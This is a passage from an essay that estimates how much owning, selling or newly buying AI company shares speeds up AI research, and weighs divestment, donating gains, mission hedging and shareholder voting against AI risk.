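If better ideas drive progress, money might matter less. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from Kaplan (2026), who writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for building models, has dominated the growth in their capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing power it used. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and helped discover how predictably models improve with more computing power, so he has no obvious reason to play down its importance.

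But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true because developers use computing power for much more than training their final models. A developer might run thousands of experiments to find a better method, then need relatively little computing power to train a model with it. The model's performance would seem to come from better ideas rather than more chips, even though finding those ideas took a lot of computing power.

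The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows how much of research is trial and error. Programmers made the training 33 times faster over 82 improvements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work.

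At that price, the whole 33-fold improvement would have cost less than $1 million in labor. The contestants could work so cheaply because their model trains in minutes. If a large developer has to test each idea on a model that costs $1 million to train, and one idea in 20 works, it spends $20 million on computing power for every success. With more money, it could test more ideas and would probably find more that work.

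Some useful ideas need very few chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements that Meta and DeepSeek used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed even under strict limits on computing power, such as a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, among the improvements that did need a lot of computing power, the amount needed doubled every year. The study also covers only published methods and counts each one equally. If the half that needed more computing power contributed most of the gains, a lack of chips would slow progress more than the count suggests.

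What people call algorithmic progress may also include things money can buy more directly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of this progress may come from better training data. A company can pay experts to write that data or use computing power to generate it. Much of the rest may come from a few methods that help more as models get larger. If so, a small developer would gain less from them. Epoch AI stresses that estimates of software progress depend on weak data, and that some could change almost tenfold under different assumptions.

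The importance of ideas is a reason to expect diminishing returns to money, but not zero returns. Having less money also seems to hold companies back. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It describes this gap as a huge handicap for the smaller companies, partly because it makes experiments harder to run.

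### When AI does the research

Until recently, a company that wanted more research labor had to find more people. Now it can also buy computing power to run more copies of an AI model. Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing power during one week in July, according to EconoTimes.

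This should make research respond more to spending on chips. In Tadepalli's equation, 1% more computing power for experiments adds 0.45% to progress if labor stays the same. Suppose AI provides 26% of the labor, and the company runs 1% more of that too. Total labor rises by 0.26%, so progress rises by about

$$0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.26 = 0.59\%.$$

If AI provided all the labor, the figure would be 1%. The 26% describes who leads the work, not how much it contributes, so the 0.59% is only an illustration.

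The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models.

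METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models themselves, didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. At first sight, this suggests that money played a small part. A company with good AI models can use them to speed up its research, whatever its share price.

Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. If AI makes researchers more productive, they will have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments. Some of the acceleration that seems to come from AI may then come from those extra experiments. With the equation above, labor alone would have to grow 3.5-fold to double progress, but if computing power grows in step, both need only double. Labor then accounts for 55% of the acceleration, and AI for less than that if some of the extra labor was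 human. Tadepalli puts AI's share at under 50%.

Anthropic's spending is consistent with this argument. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's cloud computing bill rose 2.7-fold, from $2.5 billion in 2024 to $6.8 billion in 2025. The bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, which implies growth of about 3.6-fold a year. These figures come from different sources and include computing power for customers, so they don't show how quickly the research budget grew. METR may have seen better evidence, but Anthropic had METR remove most of the material METR found most informative, and outsiders can't check.

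The effect of AI labor is also easy to overstate. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that if engineers work 1.6 times as fast with AI, overall AI progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineers are only some of the people doing research, and faster coding doesn't make experiments finish sooner. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

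AI labor also makes the shortage of chips more important, because running another AI agent takes chips away from other companies, while hiring another person doesn't. If every developer replaces people with agents, they will compete harder for the same chips, and more of their extra spending will go into higher chip prices.

### How much does 1% more spending add?

Suppose every company doing AI research permanently spends 1% more on it than it would have. A model of the kind that Whitfill and Wu use gives the speed of progress as

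$$\text{growth rate of } A = \theta A^{\phi-1} F^{\lambda},$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms, $F$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. If $\lambda$ is less than 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the speed of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this the "stepping-on-toes" effect, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Competing AI companies probably duplicate a lot, since they keep many of their results secret. I'll assume that $\lambda$ is 0.6, with 0.3 to 0.8 as a plausible range.

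Within the first year, perhaps 20% of the extra spending becomes extra chips and researchers, and the rest raises prices and pay. Research effort then rises by 0.2%, and its speed by

$$0.2\% \times 0.6 = 0.12\%.$$

If the fraction is between 10% and 40%, the speedup is between about 0.03% and 0.3%. A single guess of 0.1% seems fair.

After three to five years, suppliers have had time to build more factories and power connections, and more people have joined the field. If 80% of the extra spending then becomes extra research effort, the speedup is about 0.5%, with a reasonable range of 0.2% to 0.8%. It would be closer to 0.8% if AI could do more of the research, because companies would no longer have to wait for new researchers to train, and closer to 0.2% if there were a lasting shortage of electricity.

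When only one company spends more, its research speeds up by more than these figures, because it can take chips and researchers from its rivals. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, spending 1% more could make its research about 0.6% faster even in the first year. The rivals lose most of what it gains, so the effect on the whole field is far smaller, unless the company is much better than its rivals at using what it takes or makes discoveries that everyone else soon copies.

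Even a permanent increase in spending doesn't make research faster forever. If $\phi$ is less than 1, as most economists expect, improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. A field that moves 0.5% faster gains almost two days in a year, but it also reaches the harder problems sooner, which gradually cancels its extra speed and leaves it with a fixed lead. If research effort would have doubled every year anyway, a field with 0.8% more effort is always about four days ahead of where it would have been.

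## How large is the whole effect for a saver, a fund or a movement?

Someone who owns $10,000 of Alphabet shares probably adds about $15 a year to spending on AI research, which moves the field ahead by less than a thousandth of a second over a year. A $1 billion fund moves it ahead by a little over a minute. A movement that persuades 5% of Alphabet's investors to sell their shares sets it back by roughly five hours. Each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, mostly because nobody knows how much a company's investment depends on its share price.

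### Multiplying the links

The extra spending on AI research each year is

$$E = N \times M \times p \times f.$$

- $N$ is the net dollars held, meaning the value of the shares minus whatever the owner would otherwise hold in AI companies.
- $M$ is the price impact.
- $p$ is the yearly pass-through from market value to investment.
- $f$ is the research fraction, the part of the extra investment that goes to AI research.

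The gain in research speed is then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{E}{R} \times s,$$

where $R$ is the field's yearly spending on AI research and $s$ is the percentage by which research speeds up when everyone spends 1% more on it.

The table uses the ranges from the sections on share prices, investment and research speed, applied to Alphabet.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price impact, $M$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
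| Pass-through, $p$ | 0.1 cents | 1 cent | 4 cents |
| Research fraction, $f$ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Response of research speed, $s$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The low pass-through is close to the 0.14 cents from borrowing costs alone, and the high one is the top of the range for a company that needs outside money. The response is for spending that lasts three to five years, and is closer to 0.1 in the first year.

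*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four large AI companies' capital expenditure plans for 2026 and gets $720 billion to $740 billion. SpaceX, Oracle, the Chinese developers and others might bring the total to $1 trillion, though this is a guess. If 30% of that is for research, $R$ is $300 billion. Much of this money pays for data centers that researchers will use only later, but $E$ counts spending the same way, so the comparison is fair.

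An error in the research fraction partly cancels out. If companies devote 15% of their investment to research, not 30%, $E$ and $R$ are both half as large and the speed-up is the same. The fraction affects the speed-up only if a company splits its extra dollars differently from the rest. For example, a company short of money might cut capacity for customers before research, so research would get a below-average share of the extra dollars.

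It also doesn't matter much whether the company spends the extra money on chips or on researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the standard economic result that a company that spends its research budget well gets the same benefit from the last dollar it spends on each, because otherwise it would move money from one to the other.

### A $10,000 holding

Suppose a saver keeps $10,000 in Alphabet shares instead of shares in companies unrelated to AI. With the middle inputs, the holding adds $5,000 to Alphabet's market value. Alphabet then invests an extra $50 a year, of which $15 goes to research, or one part in 20 billion of the field's research spending. Multiplying by 0.5 gives a speed-up of one part in 40 billion. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the field gains 0.8 milliseconds in a year.

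| Result for $10,000 of Alphabet shares | All inputs low | Middle | All inputs high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added market value | $1,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Extra investment per year | $1 | $50 | $800 |
| Extra research spending per year | $0.15 | $15 | $400 |
| Time the field gains in a year | 0.003 ms | 0.8 ms | 34 ms |

The company matters about as much as the size of the holding. With the earlier pass-through guesses and the other inputs unchanged, $10,000 in Microsoft shares adds $3 a year to research, compared with $7.50 for Amazon, $15 for Alphabet and $30 for Meta. A saver who owns Alphabet can therefore cut their effect by 80% without leaving the industry by switching to Microsoft, or double it by switching to Meta. Putting $10,000 in an index fund with a quarter of its money in the four companies adds about $3 a year.

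These results are close to the first section's informal guess that selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares might cut the company's AI spending by $500. With a price impact of 0.5 and a pass-through of 0.2 cents per dollar, the sale cuts Microsoft's investment by $300 a year.

A lasting increase in spending brings progress forward by a fixed amount of time, which doesn't grow the longer the saver holds the shares. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares OpenAI's computing power for research and training with the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Both grew at nearly the same rate, with task length doubling about every seven months. In the paper's model, progress depends only on computing power. If computing power doubles every seven months, having 1% more of it means reaching each level of progress about three days sooner.

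By the same arithmetic, a $10,000 holding can move the field ahead by at most about a millisecond, no matter how long the saver keeps it. Even this assumes the holding grows as fast as the field's spending. Fitzgerald finds the four companies' capital expenditure rose 84% in a year, so most savers' holdings are becoming a smaller part of the total.

### A $1 billion fund

A fund with $1 billion of Alphabet shares has 100,000 times the saver's effect. It adds about $1.5 million a year to research spending, which moves the field ahead by 79 seconds over a year. The gain ranges from a third of a second with all inputs low to 56 minutes with all inputs high.

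Simple scaling works for the lasting effect, because $1 billion is only 0.02% of Alphabet. It fails for the temporary effect while the fund is trading. Bouchaud describes a regularity that researchers have found in many markets, called the square-root law:

$$\text{price change} \approx 0.5 \times \text{daily volatility} \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{size of the order}}{\text{daily trading volume}}}.$$

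The 0.5 is his figure for US shares. If Alphabet's daily volatility is 2% (an assumption) and investors trade $11 billion of its shares a day, selling $1 billion in one day lowers the price by about 0.3%. Selling half as much lowers it by about 0.2%, so halving the sale reduces the effect by less than half.

The lasting fall is only 0.01%, and the temporary fall is about 25 times as large. The temporary fall doesn't seem to depend on what the seller knows. Bouchaud's hedge fund placed random trades as an experiment in 2010 and 2011, and they moved prices in the short term just as much as other trades did. A fund that sells for moral reasons should therefore expect the same short-term effect as one that sells because it has bad news.

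A company can usually ignore a fall in its share price that lasts a few days, but not if it is selling shares that week. In Alphabet's $20.7 billion sale through banks in June 2026, selling the same number of shares at a price 0.3% lower would have raised $62 million less. That is 6 cents for each dollar of shares the fund sold, compared with half a cent a year from the lasting effect. The fund would have needed good timing, though, because Alphabet set the price a day after announcing the sale.

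### A movement that removes 5% of a company's investors

At a market value of $4.3 trillion, 5% of Alphabet is worth $215 billion. If investors sell that much permanently and each dollar sold lowers the company's market value by 50 cents (a price impact of 0.5), Alphabet loses about $108 billion of market value, or 2.5%. It then invests $1.1 billion less a year, including $320 million less in research. This sets AI research back by 4.7 hours over a year. The estimated delay ranges from about a minute with all inputs low to eight days with all of them high.

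We should trust this multiplication less than the one for a saver, for several reasons. First, the remaining investors have to absorb more risk as others leave. In Berk and van Binsbergen's formula, the effect grows with $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the fraction of wealth that leaves. If 5% of wealth leaves, the effect is only about 5% larger than the simple estimate, but it is 50% larger if 33% leaves and twice as large if 50% leaves.

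A bigger problem is that companies don't adjust their hurdle rates smoothly. A 2.5% lower share price would raise Alphabet's cost of capital by about 0.1 percentage points. Judging by how slowly hurdle rates respond, this would raise Alphabet's hurdle rate by an average of 0.07 points after seven to eleven years. If Alphabet changes that rate only in steps of half a point, the movement has about one chance in seven of causing a step. A step would cut investment by about $1.8 billion a year. Without one, the lower share price would not affect investment through the hurdle rate.

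Berk told Stanford Graduate School of Business that a change of less than a hundredth of a percent "cannot possibly make a difference to corporate investment". He is probably right about almost any particular decision, but even a small chance of changing a large project adds to the expected effect.

The movement could also target all four companies. Suppose they are worth $12 trillion together and 5% of their investors leave. The price impact should be higher than for one company, so assume it is 1. With an average pass-through of 0.8 cents, research spending falls by $1.4 billion a year and the field loses about 21 hours.

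If 5% of investors sold all their shares and bought bonds, the estimated effect on share prices would depend almost entirely on the model used. In standard models, a sovereign wealth fund could buy 10% of the US stock market and move prices by less than 1%, according to Inquire Europe, an institute for investment research. Selling 5% would then lower prices by less than half a percent. With Gabaix and Koijen's price impact of 5, the same sale would lower them by 25%. But the price impact of 5 comes from much smaller flows, and a 25% fall would probably attract buyers who ignore ordinary price changes, so the true effect is likely to be smaller.

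### When the money buys new shares

For new shares, the main question is how much of the money the company would have found elsewhere. Let $d$ be the displaced fraction, the part that other investors, lenders or the company's own reserves would have supplied. It replaces both the price impact and the pass-through:

$$E = N \times (1-d) \times f.$$

In the earlier example based on Alphabet's June offering, each extra dollar of orders raised about 7 cents. If Alphabet would have made up about two thirds of any shortfall by borrowing or using its reserves, about 2 cents becomes extra investment, so $d$ is 0.98. A $10,000 order then adds $200 of investment and $60 of research. Alphabet gets this money only once, while the price effect of holding the shares continues every year, so the total price effect matches the one-time effect after four years.

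A young private company with few other backers might be able to replace only half of a $10,000 investment. If it spends 60% of what it raises on AI research, the investment adds $3,000 to that research, 50 times as much as the Alphabet order. Because this is a single payment, the first-year response of 0.1 applies, and the field gains about 30 milliseconds.

For existing Alphabet shares, the middle estimate is half a cent a year for each dollar, and the high estimate is 8 cents. Some people assume a low displaced fraction for large companies too. In a reply to ashl, one commenter supposed that half of a $5 billion investment in Nvidia would go directly to building AI data centers.

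### Which input matters most

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time for the $10,000 holding, which has a middle result of 0.8 milliseconds. The last column measures uncertainty by the variance of the logarithm, assuming that the inputs are independent and that each range is equally likely to contain the true value.

| Input | Result if it is low | Result if it is high | Part of the total uncertainty |
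|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 0.08 ms | 3.2 ms | 52% |
| Price impact | 0.16 ms | 3.2 ms | 35% |
| Response of research speed | 0.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 7% |
| Research fraction | 0.4 ms | 1.3 ms | 6% |

The two financial links account for almost 90% of the uncertainty. Better evidence about how Alphabet responds to its share price would therefore improve the estimate much more than better evidence about AI research.

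The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the combined 90% range is about 0.03 to 4 milliseconds for the $10,000 holding, 3 seconds to 7 minutes for the fund, and 9 minutes to 25 hours for the movement against Alphabet. The average over all the possibilities for the saver is about 1 millisecond, slightly above the middle estimate, because the high values are much further from the middle than the low ones.

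The price impact and the pass-through are probably not independent. In a market panic, other investors are less willing to buy shares and companies have more trouble raising money, so both would probably be high.

The range for how strongly research speed responds may also be too narrow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes, the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more when developers use more computing power, which is a reason to prefer the upper half of the range. But even a response of 1 would only double the middle estimate.

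### What the estimate leaves out

**One company and the whole field.** Alphabet's own research speeds up by more than the field's. An extra $50 is one part in 4 billion of Alphabet's $200 billion budget, and with a response of 0.6, Alphabet gains about 5 milliseconds in a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar response of 0.5 for a single developer, so four times the computing power doubles its speed. The paper's scenario relies on other forecasters' judgments, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. Alphabet's gain over its rivals may be brief, because other developers soon catch up if an innovation is easy to copy, as Epoch AI points out.

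The estimate assumes that other companies keep spending the same dollar amount. If Alphabet cut its spending, Microsoft might build more to take its customers. If Microsoft replaced half of the lost research, the movement's effect would be half as large. Microsoft could instead decide that it no longer needs to build so quickly, which would make the effect larger. Rivals probably wouldn't notice the cuts in these examples, except perhaps the one caused by the movement.

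A saver has no influence on lenders or regulators, but a movement that sold $215 billion of shares would be front-page news. Some of its members would presumably also refuse to buy Alphabet's bonds, which could raise the company's borrowing costs. Politicians might take the sale as a sign that voters want stricter rules for AI. A law that delayed AI research by one week would have about 35 times the movement's yearly financial effect, so a 3% chance of causing such a law would matter about as much as the sale.

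Companies can also influence regulators. ashl guesses that a dollar of lobbying might add $20 to AI construction by making a pause less likely. If that were true, and Alphabet spent an extra 50 cents on lobbying for every $50 of extra investment, the effect of owning its shares would be about 20% larger.

**AI that speeds up AI research.** Extra research produces better models, which then help with further research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates that this feedback has about 60% of the strength it would need to keep progress accelerating without more chips or people. Below that threshold, and with steady growth, a shareholder brings progress forward by about the same amount of time with the feedback as without it. The extra money gets the field further, but the feedback speeds up the progress that would have happened anyway by the same proportion, so the field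 would also have covered that extra distance sooner without the money.

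## When is the effect large enough to matter morally?

The effect of owning AI shares on the speed of research is a reason to sell them only if faster AI research is bad. Someone who thinks faster research is good could count the same effect as a small reason to buy.

People who think speeding up AI research is bad mostly worry about safety. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably do what people intend, and a slower pace would give researchers and lawmakers more time. The online post *Investing in light of AI risk* describes the dilemma of an investor who expects AI companies to grow a lot but thinks slower development is more likely to turn out well for humanity.

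People who think faster AI research is good point to the diseases AI could help cure and the work it could make cheaper. About 60 million people die every year, so if AI made even a modest contribution to medicine, delaying it would mean many more deaths. Some also fear that if the more careful companies slow down, less careful ones will take the lead.

Many people expect AI to bring both benefits and risks. Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) quotes the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a "non-trivial tail risk" that it kills everyone. Someone with this view has to weigh earlier benefits against extra risk. If they think a speed-up is 60% likely to do harm and 40% likely to do an equal amount of good, the net expected harm is a fifth of what it would be if they were sure it would do harm.

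### What a millisecond is worth

By the estimate in the previous section, $10,000 of Alphabet shares moves AI research ahead by at most about a millisecond. To decide whether that matters, a saver needs a view on what a longer speed-up would do. Suppose that having AI a year earlier would raise the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 1 percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths. A year has about 32 billion milliseconds, so the holding causes

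$$\frac{80\text{ million}}{32\text{ billion}} = 0.0025 \text{ expected deaths}.$$

The table compares this with other views. The last column assumes that a good health charity can save a life for about $5,000.

| What having AI a year earlier does | Effect of $10,000 of Alphabet shares | Donation with an equal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the risk by 10 points | 0.025 deaths | about $130 |
| Raises the risk by 1 point | 0.0025 deaths | about $13 |
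| Raises the risk by 0.1 points | 0.00025 deaths | about $1.30 |
| Prevents 6 million deaths | 0.0002 lives saved | about $1 |

An expected 0.0025 deaths is similar to the risk from driving 200,000 miles, since American roads have about one death for every 80 million miles of driving. An average driver takes about 15 years to cover that distance, and most people think driving is acceptable because it benefits them a lot. By the same standard, a saver who holds the 1-point view should probably avoid AI shares if they lose nothing by it, but they shouldn't give up much to do so.

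The total effect matters more for a large investor. On the 1-point view, a $1 billion holding of Alphabet shares causes about 250 expected deaths. A fund manager who believed this would have a serious moral reason to act, even though a donation of $1.3 million, or 0.13% of the holding, would save as many lives.

These figures count only people alive today. Someone who also counts future generations should consider extinction far worse, which raises the harm from owning the shares. Counting future generations also raises the value of donations that reduce extinction risk, so the fair comparison is with those donations rather than with donations to a health charity.

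### Investing and donating the gains

In the discussion under ashl's 2026 LessWrong post, a commenter who works at METR argued that people worried about AI should own technology shares and donate the profits. The commenter used METR as the example and acknowledged that this could look biased. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Nvidia will spend $2 trillion on AI construction in the next couple of years, or $1 trillion if there is a pause in AI development. (Nvidia mostly sells chips to the companies that build data centers, so these figures make more sense for the whole industry.)
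2. METR has a 2.5% chance of contributing substantially to a pause, and its contribution would be 10% of the total. The expected reduction in AI construction is 2.5% × 10% × $1 trillion, or $2.5 billion.
3. Another $50 million of donations would double this effect, so each donated dollar prevents $50 of AI construction.
4. If someone invests $5 billion in Nvidia and half of it goes into AI construction, a $50 million donation cancels the harm. That is 1% of the investment, and Nvidia's shares beat the S&P 500 by about 500% over the past five years.

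The multiplication is right, and the assumption that half of the money goes into construction is very unfavorable to the commenter's own conclusion. The earlier estimate for existing Alphabet shares is half a cent a year for each dollar held. At that rate, a $5 billion holding would add $25 million a year, and a yearly donation of $500,000 would cancel it.

Other steps are too favorable. The 2.5% applies only if AI ends up looking unacceptably dangerous. If that has a 20% chance, each donated dollar prevents $10 of construction on average, instead of $50. Someone who buys Nvidia today can't collect the returns of the past five years, and if the shares are fairly priced, any extra return they can expect compensates for extra risk. METR, which has about 35 employees, also couldn't use $25 billion of profits with nearly the same effect per dollar.

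ashl replied that the result depends mostly on the assumed chance of a pause and METR's assumed part in it. ashl added that companies can lobby too, and saw no reason why lobbying for a pause should achieve more per dollar than lobbying against one. The commenter answered that there are many AI safety charities, and it is enough for the best of them to achieve 1% of the claimed effect.

The first part of ashl's reply is stronger than the second. The lobbying figures in the previous section would make the harm from owning the shares only about 20% larger, but the estimate of the donation's effect is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of 100, and the effect might be zero. ashl, who doesn't work closely with any safety organization, preferred avoiding a harm that seemed certain to relying on a benefit that seemed uncertain.

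A small donation can offset the effect of an ordinary saver's shares even if donations are much less effective than the commenter thinks. A $10,000 holding of Alphabet shares adds about $50 a year to AI investment. To offset that, the saver would need to donate $1 a year if each dollar prevents $50 of investment, or $50 a year if each dollar prevents only $1.

But a saver can avoid AI shares and donate as well, so the argument for owning them and donating the gains applies only to the money that avoiding them would cost. Suppose a fund without AI companies charges an extra 0.2% a year, which is $20 on $10,000. Switching to it from an ordinary index fund reduces AI investment by about $10 a year, so the saver would do better to stay and donate the $20 if each dollar donated prevents more than 50 cents of AI investment. If the two funds cost the same and have equally good prospects, there are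 no extra gains to donate, and the saver may as well switch. The argument also fails for people who mean to donate their gains but never do.

### The first dollar is cheap

In *Analyzing divestment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) made a case for divestment that doesn't require anyone to give up much money. An investor who already has their best portfolio loses almost nothing by moving slightly away from it, just as someone at the top of a rounded hill barely descends with their first step. The effect on the company is proportional to the amount sold, so the first dollar of divestment costs the investor extremely little relative to its effect.

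A simple model shows how this works. If an investor with wealth $W$ moves $x$ dollars out of AI companies and into other shares, the yearly cost of being less well diversified is about

$$\frac{k x^2}{2W},$$

where $k$ is the investor's aversion to risk multiplied by the variance of the difference between the two groups' returns. With a risk aversion of 3 and a difference that varies by 20% a year, both assumptions, $k$ is 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. The cost is the sure payment that would make up for the extra risk. For the effect, the earlier estimates give 0.4 cents a year of AI investment for each dollar, averaged over the four large AI companies.

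The table applies this to a saver with $100,000 in an index fund, of which $25,000 is in those companies.

| Money moved | Cost to the saver per year | Fall in AI investment per year | Fall for each dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.6 cents | $0.40 | $67 |
| $1,000 | $0.60 | $4 | $6.70 |
| $5,000 | $15 | $20 | $1.30 |
| $25,000 | $375 | $100 | $0.27 |

Selling everything is a poor deal in this example, while selling a little is a very good one. How much to sell depends on what else the saver could do with the money. If a donated dollar would prevent $r$ dollars of AI investment, and each dollar moved prevents $b$ dollars of it, the best amount to move is

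$$x = \frac{bW}{kr}.$$

If a donated dollar prevents $1 of AI investment, the saver should move about $3,300. If it prevents $50, as the METR employee estimated, the best amount to move is $67. Christiano is right that the best amount isn't zero, but moving $67 isn't worth the trouble of placing an order.

Some people have a better reason to move more money out of AI shares. An engineer at Microsoft, for example, already depends on the AI industry for a salary and perhaps for stock awards. An ordinary index fund gives them too much exposure to AI, so selling some AI shares lowers their risk and leaves them better off overall.

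Christiano also suggests funds that bet against harmful companies and buy other shares to offset the risk. Such a fund would let people with few AI shares take part, though they would have to trust it to choose the offsetting shares well.

Hauke Hillebrandt, who wrote a report on impact investing with Halstead, accepts that divesting the first dollar costs nothing but still thinks divestment isn't worth it. He relies partly on the old argument about cash-rich companies, which has been weaker since 2026. He argues more convincingly about scale, saying that each further dollar costs more to divest, that a special fund takes work to set up, and that few people would want to invest in it.

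Hillebrandt also doubts the size of the effect. In Christiano's example, an investor gives up less than $1 to reduce a harmful company's output by more than $5. Hillebrandt thinks that if this were possible, companies would routinely attack competitors by betting against their shares. That is a good argument against a 5-to-1 ratio of lost output to investor sacrifice for large sums, but not for small ones. In the example above, the ratio is above 5 only if the saver moves less than about $1,300.

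He then applies a ratio of 10 to fossil fuels. The industry takes in about $10 trillion a year and emits 35 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, or one tonne for every $285 of revenue. He considers preventing emissions this way expensive even at that favorable ratio. But at that ratio, preventing a tonne would cost about $29, less than European power plants have paid in recent years for the right to emit one. His objection therefore holds only if the ratio is much lower than 10, which it probably is for any sale large enough to matter.

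Large investors can lose a lot by excluding an entire industry. Norway's sovereign wealth fund missed out on about $2 billion by excluding tobacco, enough to pay for a huge campaign against smoking. This loss is only clear in hindsight, because tobacco shares could also have done badly.

### Owning what you oppose

Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, argues that a charity may do best by buying extra shares in the companies it opposes, a strategy she calls mission hedging. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer needs more money if more people smoke. Tobacco shares do well in that case, so owning them gives the foundation more money when it needs it.

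Let $m$ be the good that the foundation can do with one more dollar. If it moves a dollar from share $k$ to share $j$, whose returns are $r_k$ and $r_j$, the expected benefit is

$$E[m]\,E[r_j - r_k] + \text{Cov}(m,\; r_j - r_k).$$

The first term is the extra return the foundation expects. The second is positive if share $j$ does better than share $k$ in situations where money is most useful.

Suppose a donor will give $10,000 to AI safety in five years, and that AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. Other shares keep their value in both cases. AI shares gain 50% if AI advances quickly and lose 50% if it advances slowly, so they have the same average return. A donated dollar does three units of good if AI advances quickly and one unit if it advances slowly. With other shares, the donor does 20,000 units of good on average. With AI shares, the average is

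$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 15{,}000 \times 3 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 5{,}000 \times 1 = 25{,}000.$$

That is as good as donating an extra $2,500, and worth much more than avoiding the roughly $50 a year that the shares would add to AI investment. But if a dollar does three units of good when AI is slow and one when it is fast, AI shares reduce the average to 15,000 units.

So mission hedging depends on whether money becomes more useful when AI shares rise. In Roth Tran's model, it does if each additional unit of harm is worse than the last, or if a program removes a fixed fraction of the problem, as an advertising campaign might persuade a certain percentage of smokers to quit. This may not hold for AI safety. If AI advances very quickly, there may be no time to sell the shares and spend the money. Governments may also be funding safety work by then, which would make private donations less important.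 AI shares could also rise because developers have solved the safety problem, or fall because of an accident that makes new laws possible, just when campaigners need money.

Chivers and Marginal Revolution also disagree about timing. Chivers thought it pointless to bet on a catastrophe that kills everyone. The blog replied that most such scenarios include earlier periods of great alarm, when an investor could cash in put options, which gain value when share prices fall. Put options pay off in a panic and AI shares in a boom, so a donor has to guess which will come first.

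Roth Tran also considers whether owning the shares increases the harm. She cites a model in which ethical investors must make up at least 20% of a polluting company's investors before it switches to cleaner technology, and concludes that most foundations are too small to need to worry about this. As with hurdle rates, though, a threshold still leaves each smaller investor a small chance of tipping the decision. Still, she sensibly suggests that a foundation keep its holding small compared with the company, or buy shares that gain value as the problem grows without contributing to it. An anti-smoking foundation could own a maker of medical devices for smokers, for example. An equivalent for AI is harder to find, since most companies that do well when AI booms also supply it or pay for it.

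A more serious worry is that AI shares could bias their owners. Someone with $1 million of AI shares would lose $300,000 if a pause in development cut their value by 30%, and that prospect makes arguments against a pause more attractive. Moving the shares to a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can only go to charity, removes the personal gain, but the donor may still be biased by wanting more to give away.

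This bias hardly matters for a saver with no influence over AI. It could matter a great deal for a politician, a safety researcher or a major donor, whose judgment probably has far more effect on AI than their shares do. If many donors to AI safety hold AI shares, a crash would also reduce funding for the whole field at once. Under mission hedging, this is acceptable if AI progress slows too, because safety work then needs less money, but AI shares can crash while research continues at nearly the same speed.

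### Selling or voting

A shareholder who sells gives up their votes. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) uses a theoretical model to compare selling shares with keeping them and voting. In the model, if most investors care even slightly about other people, voting leads to the best outcome for society, while selling often doesn't.

In 1984, the chemical company DuPont could have spent $19 million on burning a toxic chemical but instead released it into the Ohio River, causing about $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont and would have borne $3.8 million of the cost of burning it. In the model, they would vote for burning the chemical only if they valued a dollar for other people at more than about 1 cent of their own. (There is no evidence that the family took part in the real decision.) For someone with $500,000 spread over the whole US stock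 market, the cost would have been 19 cents, so almost any concern for others would be enough for them to vote for burning it.

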